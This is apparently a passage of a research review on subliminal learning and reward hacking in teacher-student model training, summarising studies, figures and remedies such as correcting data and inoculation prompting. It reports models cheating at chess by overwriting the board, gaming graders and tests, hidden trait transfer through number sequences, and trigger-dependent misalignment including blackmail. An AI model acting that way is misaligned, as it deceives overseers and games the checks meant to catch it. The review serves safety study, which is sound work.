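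The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving in the teacher's direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasted through longer training in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier has extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student copies only these outputs, on images of random noise, and never trains on a digit.

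Language models seem to learn something simpler than the theorem allows. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, and that training on numbers the teacher generated shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. Students usually move less far than their teachers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students moved an average of 26% as far as their teachers in the teachers' direction.

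### Cheating learned from numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. In one experiment, the model played chess against an engine that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The researchers searched for a change to the teacher's internal activity that would make it cheat. The search rewarded wins and a high rating from a Claude model for how serious the cheating was. A learned judge therefore partly shaped the teacher's conduct, but it was deliberately set up to favour cheating and did not rate the numbers that the teacher later wrote for the student.

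| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats at chess | Number sequences, with the teacher's probabilities | nearly 100% | 58.3% | at most 7.3% |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences, with the teacher's probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions, as plain text | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% |

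The comparison in the first row is with students of teachers without the cheating trait. The untrained model cheated in 10.9% of games. The comparison in the second row is with prompts that had a male name or no name, and in the third row with a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions. The chess rates are approximate because they come from 64 games for each of three students, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

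The first two rows overstate the risk from ordinary synthetic data, which contains text without the probabilities behind it. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the text alone, it needed 4.5 million number sequences to pick up the French habit, instead of 90,000. The habit peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. The student partly learned another skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, when it was trained with the probabilities, but did not learn it at all without them.

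The shared starting point also mattered. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time after training on the teacher's answers, almost the same as before. It reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly, so it could learn the skill. There may be exceptions, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

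### How fragile the effect is

Most of these students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the animal preferences it studied disappeared when all of the student's weights could change. The size of the addition also mattered. With a medium-sized addition, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, but with an addition eight times larger it mentioned them in 22.0%.

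The preference also depended on the prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the preference fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. But the chess students cheated in a setting very unlike their number sequences, so a change of setting is not a dependable safeguard.

Small edits to the data can be enough to block the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that earlier experiments destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. This would be an easy precaution for a developer whose teacher and student share a base model, though paraphrasing does not remove flaws in the content itself.

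R-Zero, SGS and SOAR all start the teacher and the student as copies of one model, which subliminal learning usually needs. But their students learn from rewards for their own attempts or from their own proofs, not by learning to reproduce the teacher's text. The version of SynPro that built its teacher from the student is a closer match, because its student did learn to predict the teacher's text. None of the experiments on subliminal learning tested whether a teacher that had learned a habit such as padding from a judge of its data would pass that habit to a student through text that didn't show it.

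### Training data that contains reward hacks

The flaw may also be obvious in the data. School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025, consists of harmless tasks with answers that exploit the stated grading method. For example, the grader of a thank-you note might count words like "grateful", and the answer would be stuffed with them. A judge that used the same method would give these answers high marks.

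In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 of these examples and an equal amount of ordinary data. On 150 new tasks that could be gamed, a judge scored the student's hacking at 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. So the student learned to exploit graders beyond those in its training data.

A larger worry is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. Epifano tested for it with 56 open-ended questions and measured the share of coherent answers that a judge rated as clearly misaligned. The rate was about 1% for the student trained on reward hacks and 0.45% for the original model. Taylor and colleagues had also found only a weak effect in Qwen models. When Epifano trained the original model on bad medical advice instead, the rate was 28.5%.

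Reward hacking can cause broader harm when a model discovers the hacks through reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating, and the prompt hinted at how. The model learned to cheat almost every time. Its scores on tests of blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct also rose, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. No teacher wrote data in this experiment, so it is evidence only about what a student may do if its own reward has a loophole.

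### Remedies for the student

Epifano found that deleting bad training examples achieved surprisingly little, and that correcting them worked much better.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned answers after bad medical advice |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter of the bad examples | 26.8% |
| Correct the same quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half of the bad examples | 26.3% |
| Correct the same half | 14.1% |

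The result was similar for reward hacks. Deleting a quarter of them left the hacking score unchanged, while replacing them with honest answers lowered it by 21 points. With only three training runs per version, the plausible range for that reduction is wide, from 8 to 34 points. A judge used as a filter can only delete examples, so if it misses half of a teacher's bad ones, removing the other half may help the student less than one would expect from the share removed.

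Correct answers also helped when they were introduced after the harmful training. A short round of training on corrected medical answers cut the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and the same amount of general chat data cut it to 14.9%. Correct answers to medical questions other than the original ones worked equally well.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The student should then be less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. With two of the four instructions tested in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a small model wrote better code after training entirely on reward hacks than it had before. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated almost every time with such an instruction and almost never once it was removed. Inoculation prompting also prevented the broader misconduct in Jose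 and Stastny's experiment.

Teaching the same idea through synthetic documents had the opposite effect. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Developers who judge training data by what the student says straight after training on it could therefore be misled.

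Training the student to have good principles may not be enough either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded hacking in coding tasks. This training raised the hacking rate on one test from 3% to 38% in a model that hadn't been taught the rules, and models that had been taught them still learned to hack. However, the models taught the rules continued to hack less than the model without them on School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks are unlike the coding ones.

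### The order of the training prompts

Presenting the same prompts in a different order can change when a student begins to hack. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding problems with a loophole that let the student write its own tests and earn full reward by passing them. It defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the student's answers were hacks.

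The SimHack simulator predicts this onset without the full training run. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that the student will answer correctly, hack or do something else. It estimates how reinforcing an answer to one prompt changes these probabilities for all the others, using a few real runs, which can be on a smaller model. It can then simulate a new order of prompts many times with little compute.

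Deng and colleagues compared the simulated and real onset of hacking for eight orders of the same problems and found a rank correlation of 0.79. With only eight orders, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They had also picked four of the orders because the simulator predicted late hacking, so part of the correlation may reflect a gap between those four and the rest. The practical result is clearer, because in real training those four delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with the other four.

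Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. No teacher wrote these problems, but a teacher rewarded for the solve rate tends to produce the same order, since it has to write harder questions as the student improves. A judge that scores questions one at a time would not detect a problem with their order.

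### Tests that miss the damage

A student model's test scores can hold steady or improve even when its responses are worse. In Epifano's medical experiments, the student models scored within one point of the original model on multiple-choice exams, but a judge's ratings of their written advice differed by more than fifty points out of 100. In Cui and colleagues' failed run, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% while nearly every response continued until it reached the length limit.

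Harm can also appear only in certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards and inoculation prompting could each make a model look repaired on standard questions. The model still misbehaved as broadly as an untreated one when the prompt contained certain triggers, which were hard to predict. Epifano did not test for this, so some of the corrected students may have had the same problem.

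A language model that marks the final test may also favour the student because of where the student's training data came from. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes this bias in judges related to the model that wrote the data. The two may be the same model, one may be developed from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The bias appeared across several models and benchmarks, and was harder to detect than previously known biases of language model judges.

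A judge could mislead by favoring students trained on its own data. Suppose two students are equally good, but one trained on data from model X and the other on data from an unrelated model, Y. If X is the judge, it might prefer the first student in 60% of comparisons, which would look like a real advantage for X's data. The second student might win by the same margin if Y is the judge, and a developer who used both judges would notice the contradiction.

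The teachers in *Preference Leakage* were not trained against the judges, so this too is evidence by analogy. The bias could well be stronger if the same model supplied the teacher's reward and later graded the student, because the teacher would have learned to write what that judge scores highly and the student would have been trained on that writing.
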